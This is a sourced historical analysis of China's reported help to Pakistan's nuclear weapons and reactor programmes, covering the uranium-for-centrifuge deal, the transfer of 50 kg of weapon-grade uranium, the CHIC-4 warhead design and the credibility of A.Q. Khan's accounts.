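# Chinese assistance to Pakistan's nuclear weapons and reactor programmes

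## The China–Pakistan alliance, the ingredients of a bomb and the rules on nuclear trade

From the 1970s onward, China reportedly helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, and it has openly built most of Pakistan's nuclear power reactors. For the weapons, China reportedly provided a warhead design it had already tested, enough weapon-grade uranium for two bombs, and supplies for Pakistan's own uranium enrichment plant. Chinese diplomats have repeatedly denied helping with the weapons. Most of what outsiders know about this help comes from US government papers, from A.Q. Khan, the metallurgist who ran the enrichment plant, and from bomb plans that Libya had bought from Khan's network and gave up in its 2003 disarmament.

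The evidence that China helped Pakistan build a bomb has improved. The National Security Archive (2004), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records, said that nothing had conclusively tied China to the Pakistani bomb until Chinese-language material turned up among the Libyan papers. It still considered the origins of the nuclear relationship a matter for speculation. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service (CRS), in *China: Nuclear and Missile Proliferation* (2026), states as fact that China assisted Pakistan's weapons programme.

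### Hostility to India

Pakistan was an unlikely friend for China, since it was anti-communist and had joined two Western military pacts in 1954 and 1955. As late as 1959, after China crushed a revolt in Tibet, Pakistan's military ruler, Ayub Khan, proposed a joint defence with India, but the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, turned him down. The CIA's *Pakistani–Chinese Communist Relations* (1969), a memorandum kept secret for four decades, traced Pakistan's turn towards China to that refusal and to the border war of October 1962, in which China beat India. Western and Soviet arms then poured into India, and Ayub reckoned that India could now face China without moving any units from Pakistan's border. In *Letter From President Ayub to President Johnson*, he complained of "massive arms aid to India" and insisted that China had no plan to invade.

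In 1963 Pakistan and China reached agreements on trade in January, their border in March and an air route in September. The border runs along the northern edge of Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. India regarded the land as its own and protested on 5 March, in notes that it also sent to the United Nations. That July the Chinese foreign minister, Chen Yi, promised Pakistan's ambassador that China would come to Pakistan's defence against Indian or American aggression. Tang (2012), in *Beyond India*, found the record of that conversation in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's archive, along with signs that China was quite cautious. Until early 1964 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, would not back Pakistan over Kashmir, because he expected India to respond with claims about Tibet. Tang also argues that India was the main reason for the friendship but not the only one, since China wanted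 partners in its contest with the Soviet Union for influence in Asia and Africa.

India and Pakistan went to war over Kashmir in 1965. India struck towards Lahore on 6 September, and Washington suspended military aid to both sides. On 16 September China gave India three days to dismantle military works on the border between Tibet and Sikkim or face "grave consequences". Two days later Ayub began to look for a way out of the war. China extended its deadline and then announced that India had complied. The CIA's analysts considered the announcement lame and saw a humiliating retreat from a threat that China had made where the risk was low. Tang takes the threat more seriously, because India had both superpowers behind it and could have hit back. China stayed out of the fighting, and Pakistan accepted a ceasefire.

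China did send Pakistan weapons afterwards. By mid-1969 the CIA had counted at least 78 MiG-19 fighters, 12 Il-28 light bombers and 160 T-59 tanks, plus enough mortars and recoilless rifles for two infantry divisions. Most of this had arrived by the end of 1966. The analysts thought it at least as important that India had to keep two thirds of its forces available against China.

Sources disagree about when China became Pakistan's main arms supplier. The National Security Archive dates the change to the American cut-off in 1965. Lalwani (2023), in *A Threshold Alliance*, found from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's arms-transfer database that China led in cumulative value by 1972. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) dates the change to after the US sanctions of 1990. The earlier dates fit better with a report by the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think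 tank, that almost 75% of Pakistan's tanks and 65% of its air force's planes were of Chinese origin by the early 1980s. The United States again supplied arms in quantity during the Afghan war of the 1980s, which may explain CFR's later date.

The China–Pakistan relationship is an alliance only in a loose sense. China avoids formal alliances, and in 1969 the CIA called the relationship one of convenience, when Pakistan was already seeking arms elsewhere. But dealings reported in December 1968 resembled the later nuclear trade. State Department analysts wrote that Pakistan's military had apparently given the Chinese access to its American F-104 fighters, in breach of its agreement with the Pentagon, while China was lending Pakistan money without interest. Pakistan could thus offer China access to Western technology in return for help.

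According to the Nuclear Museum, Pakistan decided to seek a bomb after India defeated it in December 1971, when it lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, and almost 100,000 of its soldiers became prisoners. The next month its new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, told the country's scientists to build one. India's nuclear test on 18 May 1974 made the matter urgent. A day later, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Bhutto declared that Pakistan would make nuclear bombs even if its people had to eat grass.

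### What a uranium bomb needs

A bomb needs fissile material (material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), a working design, and a means of delivery. Fissile material is usually the hardest to get.

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is about 1% heavier and chemically almost identical. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two isotopes, so enrichment plants use the difference in weight. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains at least 20% uranium-235, and weapon-grade material about 90%.

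Pakistan enriched uranium with gas centrifuges. A conversion plant first turns uranium into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that becomes a gas when gently heated. The gas goes into a tall cylinder spinning at tens of thousands of turns a minute. Molecules containing the heavier uranium-238 concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one pass achieves so little, engineers connect thousands of machines in a cascade, in which each stage feeds its richer gas to the next.

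Natural uranium contains 0.71% uranium-235. If an enrichment plant discards waste that still contains 0.3%, each kilogram of 90% material requires (90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.71 − 0.3), or about 219, kilograms of natural uranium, because all the uranium-235 must end up in either the product or the waste. It also takes about 193 separative work units (SWU), the measure of enrichment effort. Mian, in *Pakistan*, counts 50 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium as enough for two weapons. At 25 kilograms, one weapon thus requires about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium and 4,800 SWU. If each centrifuge produces 2 SWU a year, 2,400 of them would have to run continuously for a year.

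A state that already has highly enriched uranium (HEU) can save another state years of work with one small shipment, since 25 kilograms of uranium metal fills only about 1.3 litres. The recipient would otherwise have to build its own centrifuges. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), each centrifuge of a type that Libya later ordered from Khan had about 100 parts, so an order for 10,000 meant roughly a million parts. Khan left a Dutch engineering firm for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied centrifuge blueprints and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers. His laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978, but by Laufer's dating Pakistan did not have enough HEU for a weapon until the mid-1980s, about a decade after Khan brought the stolen plans.

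In an implosion weapon, conventional explosives squeeze a ball or shell of fissile material until a chain reaction runs through it, and the explosives must fire almost perfectly together. Scientists can do much of the design work in modest laboratories, without any fissile material. But they cannot easily be confident that the weapon will work without a nuclear test, and a design that another country has already tested provides much of that confidence.

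Delivering a nuclear weapon requires an aircraft or missile, and a warhead small and light enough for it to carry. China has helped Pakistan with delivery too. *Chinese-Pakistani Nuclear/Missile Ties and the Balance of Power* (Paul, 2003) cites reports that China supplied about 30 M-11 short-range missiles in the early 1990s. The nuclear trade rules do not cover missiles, which fall under the guidelines of a separate group of exporters. China follows those guidelines but has not joined the group.

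Plutonium is another fissile material that a bomb can use. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and extracts the plutonium. Ordinary chemistry can separate plutonium from uranium because they are different elements, so this route needs no cascades, but it requires a reactor and a plant that handles intensely radioactive fuel behind heavy shielding. Pakistan tried this route early on and had a contract with France for a reprocessing plant at Chashma, but France drastically slowed the work in 1978. As a result, Pakistan produced enriched uranium first, and Mian dates the first of its four military plutonium reactors, at Khushab, only to 1997–98. Pakistan has come to rely more on plutonium, which allows lighter, more compact warheads.

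Any power reactor that burns uranium also makes some plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, so even the sale of a civilian reactor raises concerns about weapons.

### The rules on nuclear supply

Governments settled on safeguards, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check a country's accounts of its nuclear material and visit its plants to detect any diversion to weapons. Their effectiveness depends on how much of the country they cover. Under item-specific safeguards, inspectors might monitor one supplied reactor and its fuel, for example, while an enrichment plant elsewhere in the country stays closed to them. Full-scope safeguards cover every nuclear facility and all nuclear material in the country. Pakistan could accept item-specific safeguards and keep its bomb programme, but accepting full-scope safeguards would have meant opening Khan's plant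 at Kahuta. A supplier that insists on full-scope safeguards is therefore, in practice, refusing to sell to Pakistan.

The main treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, and two of its provisions are relevant to a supplier like China.

Article I bars a nuclear-weapon state from transferring nuclear weapons to anybody and from assisting a non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make or acquire them. The treaty counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. China qualifies because it first tested in October 1964, but Pakistan, which first tested in 1998, cannot qualify under the present text. Pakistan has never joined the treaty, but Article I binds the supplier whether or not the recipient is a member. Any help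 China gave Pakistan's weapons programme after becoming a party was therefore a breach.

Article III.2 covers civilian trade. It bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed or prepared for processing, using or producing fissile material, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the nuclear material involved is under IAEA safeguards. Supplying such equipment to an uninspected plant therefore falls under Article I if the plant serves weapons, and breaches Article III.2 if its purposes are peaceful.

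The NPT requires full-scope safeguards only of non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined it, and Pakistan has not. In January 1992, when American diplomats objected to the planned sale of a power reactor to Pakistan, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's proliferation expert replied that the IAEA would safeguard the reactor and that the NPT required nothing more. He had a good case on the wording, because Article III.2 requires safeguards on the material in the deal, not on everything else the buyer owns.

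Exporting states set stricter rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which they formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. India had taken the plutonium for that test from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. The NSG's guidelines, as CRS describes them, prohibit reactor projects in a country without safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, but how far that rule applies to China's later sales is disputed. The NSG is not a treaty body. Its members decide by consensus, so one member can block a decision, and the group cannot punish a member that ignores the guidelines. Other governments can protest or impose their own sanctions.

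Enforcement of the NPT is not much stronger. The treaty contains no procedure of its own for dealing with non-compliance, according to a legal summary, *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can call on it to remedy the breach and can report the state to the UN Security Council, where China holds a veto.

### When the rules began to bind China

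For two decades China stayed outside these rules on principle. It treated the NPT as what the National Security Archive calls "another unequal treaty", a reference to the agreements that foreign powers forced on China in the nineteenth century. In China's view, the treaty let the great powers keep their arsenals while sovereign countries had to give up a means of self-defence. China's declared position was that other states had a right to develop nuclear weapons by their own efforts, as it had done, but that it would not help them. According to a 1998 US State Department report cited by CRS, China did not oppose the spread of nuclear weapons to new states in the 1960s and 1970s. Chinese officials still called the NPT discriminatory in 1986.

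China joined the IAEA in January 1984, the NPT in March 1992 and the NSG in 2004. The legality of each transfer depends on these dates. Before 1984 China had joined none of the three, so even a gift of weapon-grade uranium broke no nuclear treaty that bound it. IAEA membership did not by itself oblige China to demand safeguards from its customers. Chinese diplomats said in 1989 that China had required safeguards from every buyer of its nuclear goods since joining, but this was a statement of policy. A transfer to Pakistan could violate the NPT only from March 1992. In May 1996 China also publicly pledged not to assist unsafeguarded nuclear facilities. The NSG's tougher condition on reactor sales applied to China only from 2004, after it had signed contracts for two reactors at Chashma.

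Set against those dates, the main reported transfers line up as follows.

| Date | What China reportedly supplied | Account | Rules that China had accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | 15 tonnes of UF6 and 50 kg of weapon-grade uranium | Khan's claims, in Mian | None before 1984 |
| Early 1980s | Design of the bomb in China's fourth nuclear test (1966) | Laufer | None before 1984 |
| 1986 | Tritium, which can raise a bomb's yield | Paul | IAEA membership |
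| 1990s | Help with the unsafeguarded Khushab plutonium reactor | Paul | NPT from March 1992 |
| 1994–95 | Ring magnets for centrifuge bearings | Paul | NPT |
| 1996 | A special furnace and diagnostic equipment | Paul | NPT; also the pledge, if after May 1996 |
| Contracts before 2004 | Two power reactors at Chashma | CRS | NPT from March 1992 |
| After 2004 | Further power reactors at Chashma | CRS | NPT and NSG guidelines |

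## Weapon-grade uranium in exchange for centrifuge technology

By A.Q. Khan's account, China supplied the weapon-grade uranium, along with uranium gas for his plant, and in return Pakistan taught Chinese engineers to build centrifuges. American intelligence agencies had signs of a deal long before Khan wrote about it, and they dated its start to 1974.

### China's commitments of 1974 and 1976

In January 1983 the US intelligence agencies finished a top-secret estimate, *Chinese Policy and Practices Regarding Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* (1983). The CIA released a heavily censored copy some thirty years later, and Burr (2013) summarised the legible parts in *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates*. According to the estimate, China gave "verbal consent" in 1974 to help Pakistan develop a "nuclear blast" capability, and in 1976 made a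 "hedged and conditional commitment" to provide nuclear weapons technology. Censors removed so much of the supporting evidence that outsiders cannot tell whether it came from, for example, an intercepted message or a Pakistani official's unverified claim.

If the 1974 date is right, China probably agreed to help before Pakistan had any centrifuge technology to offer. Khan was still working in the Netherlands that year. According to Laufer, he first wrote to Bhutto in September. By Khan's own account, he did not explain the enrichment process to Bhutto until 20 December.

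Khan's account of the deal became public in 2009, when R. Jeffrey Smith and Joby Warrick of The Washington Post obtained papers he had written around the time of his downfall in 2003–04. The USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009), a digest of press reports, reprinted their story in full. Khan wrote that Mao Zedong and Bhutto set the terms in a conversation in mid-1976. Mao died that September, and Khan travelled to Beijing for the funeral with two other Pakistani officials, including the foreign secretary, Agha Shahi. Khan said that over several days there he briefed three senior figures in China's nuclear weapons programme, Liu Wei, Li Jue and Jiang Shengjie, on how European centrifuges could speed up China's lagging enrichment work.

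Khan and the American analysts agree on 1976, and neither could have copied the other. The estimate was still secret when Khan wrote his papers, and US officials had not seen those papers when the Post published its story. The two accounts differ on how firm the deal was. Khan described terms that Mao and Bhutto had settled, whereas the analysts described a conditional promise. The analysts' wording fits the circumstances better. Khan had only had his own laboratory since 31 July 1976, and it would not enrich any uranium until April 1978. In Beijing he could offer copied blueprints and what he had learned in the Netherlands, but no working machine, so China had good reason to wait and see whether his centrifuges worked.

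### What Pakistan gave: the plant at Hanzhong

China had a reason to be interested in centrifuge technology because gaseous diffusion, the method it used to make its bomb uranium, consumed enormous amounts of electricity. Gaseous diffusion involves pumping UF6 gas through a long series of porous barriers that the lighter molecules pass slightly more easily. Zhang (2015), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, found that Chinese researchers had worked on centrifuges since 1958 but that China emphasised the work only from the mid-1970s, when Khan appeared.

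"Chinese experts started coming regularly to learn the whole technology," Khan wrote, and Pakistan built a guesthouse for them at his centrifuge research centre. In December 2003 Khan said in *A Letter Written by A.Q. Khan to His Wife* that the cooperation had lasted 15 years and that Pakistan had "put up a centrifuge plant at Hanzhong", about 250 kilometres south-west of Xian. He counted 135 C-130 transport flights carrying machines, valves, flow meters, pressure gauges and inverters (devices that supply the high-frequency current for centrifuge motors) to China. Teams from each country stayed in the other for weeks at a time.

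Two American documents from 1983 broadly support this account. In the January estimate, analysts referred to Chinese "involvement" in Pakistan's enrichment programme, and Burr thinks they probably meant centrifuge technology that Pakistan was sharing with China. The State Department concluded that year that the two countries had cooperated on "fissile material production". *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed*, a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, quotes that finding.

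Hanzhong did have a centrifuge plant, but it was much less impressive than Khan suggested. In *A.Q. Khan's Thirteen-Page Confession*, written for Pakistani investigators in 2004, Khan boasted of a "historic contract for a giant plant in China". Zhang found that the plant was a pilot facility, built and run in the mid-1980s at a site called Plant 405. It did not work well, and in the early 1990s China decided to replace it with centrifuges from Russia. The first Russian-supplied unit, with a capacity of 200,000 SWU a year, started up in February 1997.

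Zhang could not establish whether Khan had contributed much to the pilot plant. The centrifuges there were apparently supercritical, which hints that he did. Supercritical centrifuges have long rotors that spin faster than the speeds at which they naturally vibrate. The European designs that Khan copied work this way, while Russian centrifuges of the period were short and stayed below those speeds. But Chinese engineers had been studying centrifuges for decades and could have chosen long rotors on their own. Either way, China got little lasting use from the technology it had reportedly received in exchange for weapon-grade uranium.

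### What China gave: uranium gas

In the letter to his wife, Khan listed drawings of a nuclear weapon and three shipments of uranium: 50 kilograms of enriched uranium, 10 tons of natural UF6 and 5 tons of UF6 enriched to 3%. He added that China had helped the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC), the rival of his own Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), with a plant for making UF6, a reactor for producing plutonium and a reprocessing plant. In the 2004 statement he also took credit for this help, saying that China had given it because he had helped China.

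Pakistan needed the Chinese gas because it was having trouble making its own UF6, the material that Khan's centrifuges enriched. Khan said that this supply allowed his laboratory to begin producing bomb-grade uranium in 1982. *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) reports that he gave a different date in a 2009 television interview, saying that the laboratory had reached 90% enrichment by early 1983.

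The 3% gas may have mattered at least as much as the 50 kilograms, which most accounts of the bargain focus on. UF6 is about two thirds uranium by weight, so ten tonnes of natural UF6 contains about 6.8 tonnes of uranium. Each kilogram of weapon-grade material requires about 219 kilograms of natural uranium, so ten tonnes of the natural gas is enough for about 31 kilograms, or slightly more than one bomb at 25 kilograms each.

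Five tonnes of UF6 enriched to 3% contains only 3.4 tonnes of uranium, but a far larger share of it can become weapon-grade. If the waste is again 0.3%, that share is (3 − 0.3) ÷ (90 − 0.3), or about 3%. The shipment could therefore have yielded about 100 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, enough for four bombs.

Starting from 3% enriched uranium would also have reduced the work needed for each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium from 193 SWU to about 79. Well over half the effort goes into the first few per cent of enrichment, because the plant has to process so much material at that stage. The Chinese plant had already put about 11,600 SWU into the 3% shipment, more than it had put into the 50 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium.

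These sums depend on one line in a hurried letter, and Khan did not say how his laboratory used the 3% gas. But China had such material to spare. Power reactors typically burn uranium enriched to about 3%, and the diffusion plant at Lanzhou, in north-western China, had switched to making reactor fuel in 1980.

### Fifty kilograms from Urumqi

The weapon-grade uranium came after the first technical exchanges and for a different reason. As the programme advanced, Pakistan's leaders grew afraid that Israel or India would bomb it. According to Khan, General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, sent him and another general to Beijing in mid-1982 to ask to borrow enough weapon-grade uranium for a few weapons. Deng Xiaoping, by then China's leader, approved the request.

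Khan, the general and two others then flew in a Pakistani C-130 to Urumqi, in the far west of China. Chinese soldiers packed the uranium as one-kilogram ingots in five lead-lined steel boxes, ten to a box, and the plane took them to Islamabad. The packing is believable, since too much weapon-grade uranium in one place can start a chain reaction by itself, and small separate lots reduce that danger.

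In *Eating Grass* (2012), a history of the Pakistani bomb, the retired brigadier Feroz Hassan Khan dated the mission to 1981 and named the general as Syed Zamin Naqvi. He wrote that two events that year prompted it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June, and a crash of Pakistan's own centrifuges persuaded Zia that a natural disaster could stop the programme as easily as an air raid. A request soon after Osirak makes sense, but A.Q. Khan was on the plane by his own account, and the first press report of his letter, in September 2009, also dated the delivery to the summer of 1982, according to Rediff's *Pak had nuke links with Iran, North Korea, says A Q Khan*. The public record doesn't settle the date. The legal position is the same either way, because China had not accepted any of the nuclear rules by 1982. A.Q. Khan argued that the deal broke no treaty, since neither country had signed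 the NPT.

Khan wrote that Pakistan kept the Chinese uranium in storage until 1985, by which time it had made a few bombs with uranium of its own. He then got Zia's permission to ask whether China wanted its material back. A few days later, China replied that the loan was "now to be considered as a gift", in gratitude for Pakistan's help. Khan's laboratory promptly shaped the metal into hemispheres for two weapons.

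The loan is odd, but it fits the "hedged and conditional" promise of 1976, since China could ask for the uranium back if Pakistan no longer needed it or if the politics changed. The gift is harder to excuse, because the Chinese premier, Zhao Ziyang, had said at a White House dinner in January 1984 that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. If Khan's dates are right, China gave up its claim to two bombs' worth of uranium in 1985.

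### How many years the uranium was worth

Enriching 50 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium takes about 9,650 separative work units (SWU), at 193 SWU per kilogram. If each of Khan's centrifuges produced 2 SWU a year, 1,000 of them would have needed almost five years to do that much work.

What this meant for Pakistan depends on the actual output of the plant at Kahuta. In July 1982, US analysts estimated that output in bombs rather than SWU, projecting that Pakistan could have five to ten uranium weapons by the end of 1986. Burr calls this far too high and writes that Pakistan would barely have one weapon in 1987. Laufer's chronology gives a date in between, with enough HEU for one weapon by the mid-1980s. If each weapon takes 25 kilograms and production of weapon-grade uranium started in mid-1982, these figures convert as follows.

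| Evidence on Kahuta's output | Enrichment work per year | Time needed for 50 kg |
|---|---|---|
| US projection of July 1982: five to ten weapons by the end of 1986 | 5,400–10,700 SWU | 1–2 years |
| Laufer: enough for one weapon by the mid-1980s (taken as mid-1985) | 1,600 SWU | 6 years |
| Burr: barely one weapon in 1987 | Just under 1,000 SWU | 10 years |

The true figure was probably below ten years but well above the two implied by the American projection, which proved wrong. Kahuta's output was growing, so producing enough uranium for a second bomb would have taken less time than for the first. Pakistan also had to master the explosives and electronics, so a shortage of finished weapons in 1987 does not necessarily mean a shortage of uranium.

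If the uranium stayed in storage until 1985 while Kahuta produced enough for Pakistan's first bombs, it did not help Pakistan build those bombs sooner. Until then it served as a reserve that would have left Pakistan with enough material for two weapons if Israeli or Indian aircraft had destroyed Kahuta in 1983. Zia reportedly had such an attack in mind when he asked for the uranium. From 1985 it added to the material available for Pakistan's arsenal.

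China gave up little by supplying the uranium. Zhang's *The History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in China* puts the Lanzhou plant's capacity at about 180,000 SWU a year by 1978. At that rate, the plant could have produced the 50 kilograms in under three weeks. Between 1964 and 1979 it did enough work for about 6 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, of which Pakistan's share would be less than 1%. Zhang also writes that in the early 1980s the government decided to cut production of both HEU and plutonium.

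### Khan as a witness

Much of this account comes from A. Q. Khan, who wrote it down when he was in serious trouble. In October 2003 investigators intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from his network to Libya. On 10 December he wrote to his wife that Pakistan's government might make him a scapegoat or even "get rid of" him. He told her to contact Simon Henderson, a British journalist, and "give him all the details". His long statement came out of questioning by Pakistan's intelligence service, the ISI, early in 2004. That February he took all the blame for the network's sales on television. The president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him the next day and put him under house arrest.

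Henderson, who had moved to a Washington think tank, published extracts from the letter in the London Sunday Times in September 2009 and gave papers to the Post, which confirmed that they were genuine and said it had corroborated much of their content through interviews in Pakistan and elsewhere. Fox News later released the letter and the statement in full. But Jeffrey Lewis, an American proliferation scholar, pointed out in Arms Control Wonk's *Where Are The Rest of Khan's Docs?* (2011) that neither document mentions the flight from Urumqi, the loan or the eventual gift in gratitude. Those details apparently come from a five-page summary of the dealings with China that the Post had seen but Fox had not released. Outside researchers therefore could not check the best-known part of the story against Khan's own words.

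Khan gave the amount as 50 kilograms in both published papers, but called it only "enriched uranium" in the letter and "weapon-grade" in the statement. He also told the investigators that a Chinese minister had "gifted" it at his personal request, without mentioning that it began as a loan.

Lewis thought the press had trusted Khan too much. He argued in *Leaks and Motives of AQ Khan* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) that Khan wanted to show that powerful people had approved everything he did and that all of it had served Pakistan. Albright and Brannan were harsher in *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan*. They wrote of Khan's "long history of shading the truth" and accused Henderson of having been lenient with him since the early 1990s in the hope of writing his biography. They were criticising a later Post story, based on the same papers, in which Khan claimed that a Pakistani general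 had promised Iran finished bombs. Khan then dismissed that story as a "pack of lies", although the Post had verified that he wrote the statement behind it.

His statement contains plain errors and boasts. He dated Iran's revolution to 1985, six years late. He claimed that by 1984 Pakistan had made all the components for 30 nuclear devices, which is incompatible with an arsenal of barely one weapon in 1987. He also repeated a North Korean official's story that Russia had given North Korea 200 kilograms of plutonium in the mid-1950s. Lewis rejected this story in Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011) after finding that the transfer would have taken about two thirds of the plutonium the Soviet Union separated in 1955.

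By the same test, the Chinese uranium is entirely plausible, since producing it would have taken Lanzhou less than three weeks. Khan had a motive to exaggerate, because he wanted to look important and it was flattering that a rising superpower would trade bomb material for his knowledge. But he was writing for Pakistani investigators who could ask the generals involved, and in the letter he was threatening to expose secrets, which works only if the secrets are real. The ISI left China out of its report. Fox News' *New A.Q. Khan Documents Suggest Pakistan Spread Nuclear Weapon Technology* says that Western intelligence agencies received that report in place of access to Khan.

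People who did not depend on Khan provide better support. Fred McGoldrick, a senior State Department official under Presidents Reagan and Clinton, told the Post that the United States had learned of both the uranium and the bomb design in the 1980s. Washington confronted China privately, and China denied it. Other officials said that nuclear-related materials from Pakistan had since been found with particles bearing the "signatures" of China's bomb programme. Such particles are good evidence that Chinese material reached Pakistan, but they cannot show that there were 50 kilograms of it or that China first lent it and then gave it away.

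Feroz Hassan Khan's *Eating Grass* is a less independent source than it appears. Its date and the general's name go beyond what the Post printed, but it relies on A.Q. Khan's accounts for the storage and the gift, and it repeats the Post's sentence about the hemispheres almost word for word. Pakistan's foreign ministry called the Post's report "baseless". China's foreign ministry would not discuss A.Q. Khan's specific claims and said that China strictly observed its duty to prevent proliferation.

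The transfer of weapon-grade uranium is therefore well supported. The details of the flight and the loan are believable but rest largely on Khan's account. His explanation of China's motive deserves the most suspicion. He told the investigators that the gift showed how much China valued the technology "they received from me". But if the American estimate is right, China had agreed in 1974 to help Pakistan towards a bomb, when Khan was still employed in the Netherlands.

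## The tested warhead design

The weapon drawings that Khan listed alongside the uranium probably showed a warhead that China had exploded on 27 October 1966, in its fourth nuclear test. American analysts called both the test and the device CHIC-4. The device was an implosion weapon that used highly enriched uranium, the material Pakistan was learning to make. *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* (Reed, 2008) gives its yield as 12 kilotons, a little less than that of the Hiroshima bomb. Thomas Reed, who designed weapons at the Livermore laboratory in California before becoming secretary of the US Air Force, lists CHIC-4 as China's "export model".

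China tested it as a complete weapon. A Dongfeng-2 missile carried the warhead to the test site, where it exploded 569 metres above the ground. China's first device, two years earlier, had weighed 3,410 pounds (about 1,550 kilograms) and sat on a tower. The device in the drawings that Libya later gave up weighed about 1,000 pounds (450 kilograms). Anyone who held those drawings therefore had a design that China had already made smaller and tested successfully.

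### What a successful test is worth

In July 1945 the United States tested an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert before using one on Nagasaki. It dropped a simpler uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing it first, because its scientists were confident it would work.

A country can check part of an implosion weapon without a nuclear explosion. In a cold test, engineers replace the fissile core with inert material, fire the explosives and measure the result. A successful test shows that the explosives work, but without a chain reaction it can't show how large the nuclear explosion would be, or whether there would be one at all. A design that has already worked in a nuclear test largely removes this uncertainty, as long as the recipient copies it closely and checks its own version with cold tests.

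In a secret estimate of January 1983, American analysts similarly thought that Pakistan could develop a weapon without Chinese help, but that seeing China's designs and test results "might be crucial" if Pakistan was to trust a weapon it had never exploded, according to Rediff's *China gave Pakistan nuclear weapon design?* (2013).

In the 1980s, a nuclear test would have used up a whole bomb's worth of uranium when Pakistan had little to spare, and foreign seismic stations would probably have detected it. American aid also depended on Pakistan's not testing. According to the National Security Archive, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the Carter administration waived its nuclear sanctions on Pakistan for as long as Pakistan did not explode a weapon. With a proven design, Pakistan's generals could trust their bomb without testing it, and so keep the aid.

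### Evidence that Pakistan had the design

The best evidence came from documents that Libya gave to international inspectors after its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, decided to abandon his nuclear programme. *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) describes them, citing officials and weapons experts who knew their contents. The documents were in two shopping bags from a tailor's shop in Islamabad, one holding drawings and blueprints and the other holding instructions for making and assembling an implosion bomb that could fit on a large ballistic missile. One expert compared the papers to what a worker would have on the factory floor, and called the design very old but very well engineered.

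The main documents were entirely in English, and only a few secondary papers contained Chinese text, but other evidence also pointed to a Chinese origin. The device resembled one that China was known to have tested in the 1960s. The bags also contained notes suggesting that Chinese experts had continued to coach Pakistani scientists in the finer points of bomb-building for several years. The notes are the most telling evidence because they suggest sustained Chinese help, whereas a blueprint alone could have been stolen.

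Some of the papers were printed, others were handwritten, and many were copies of copies. Someone had added published articles from American weapons laboratories, and a few key parts of the design were missing. Publicly, these details come only from unnamed officials, who told Warrick and Slevin that the device "appears similar" to a Chinese weapon of the 1960s but did not say which one. Other sources identify the design as CHIC-4. Experts from the United States, Britain and the IAEA had all analysed the documents, so the finding did not depend on one government's assessment.

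American intelligence had suspected as much for twenty years. In December 1979 the CIA reviewed the evidence of Chinese involvement in Pakistan's bomb and, according to Burr, had no hard evidence. By January 1983 analysts saw a "possibility" that China had provided a "fairly comprehensive package of proven nuclear weapon design information". In a paper that June, the State Department said China had possibly helped with "nuclear device design". The analysts' growing suspicion fits a transfer in 1981 or 1982, when China also reportedly supplied the uranium.

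According to the Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing* (1991), American agents discovered in 1983 that China had given Pakistan the complete design of a tested weapon. Experts at the US weapons laboratories analysed the design and found that the bomb would work every time, even if it was built with small errors. US officials had a model of the bomb made and showed it to Pakistani diplomats.

The Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks exports that could be used to make weapons, was campaigning at the time for the United States to suspend China's trade privileges, so it had a reason to choose the most damning version. It also put the yield as high as 20 to 25 kilotons, about twice Reed's figure and closer to the 22 kilotons he gives for China's first test. But twelve years before Libya gave up its papers, the group said that Pakistan had a complete Chinese design, and that central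 claim held up well.

According to Smith and Warrick in *Pakistan’s Khan confirms China’s help with nukes*, Khan wrote that the uranium flown from Urumqi came with a blueprint for a simple weapon that China had already tested. His letter to his wife, which also mentions the drawings, dates from December 2003, two months before the Post reported what was in the shopping bags. So he did not take the idea from the press, though the doubts about him as a witness apply here too.

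Reed's account is the most specific and the hardest to check. He writes that Deng Xiaoping began transferring nuclear weapons technology to Pakistan in 1982 and that the transfers included the CHIC-4 blueprints. Much of Reed's information came from Danny Stillman, the head of technical intelligence at the Los Alamos laboratory. Chinese weapons scientists invited Stillman to tour their facilities in 1990, and his hosts gave him the date, purpose and yield of every Chinese test. Leaders of the Chinese weapons laboratories confirmed the results to Reed in 2005.

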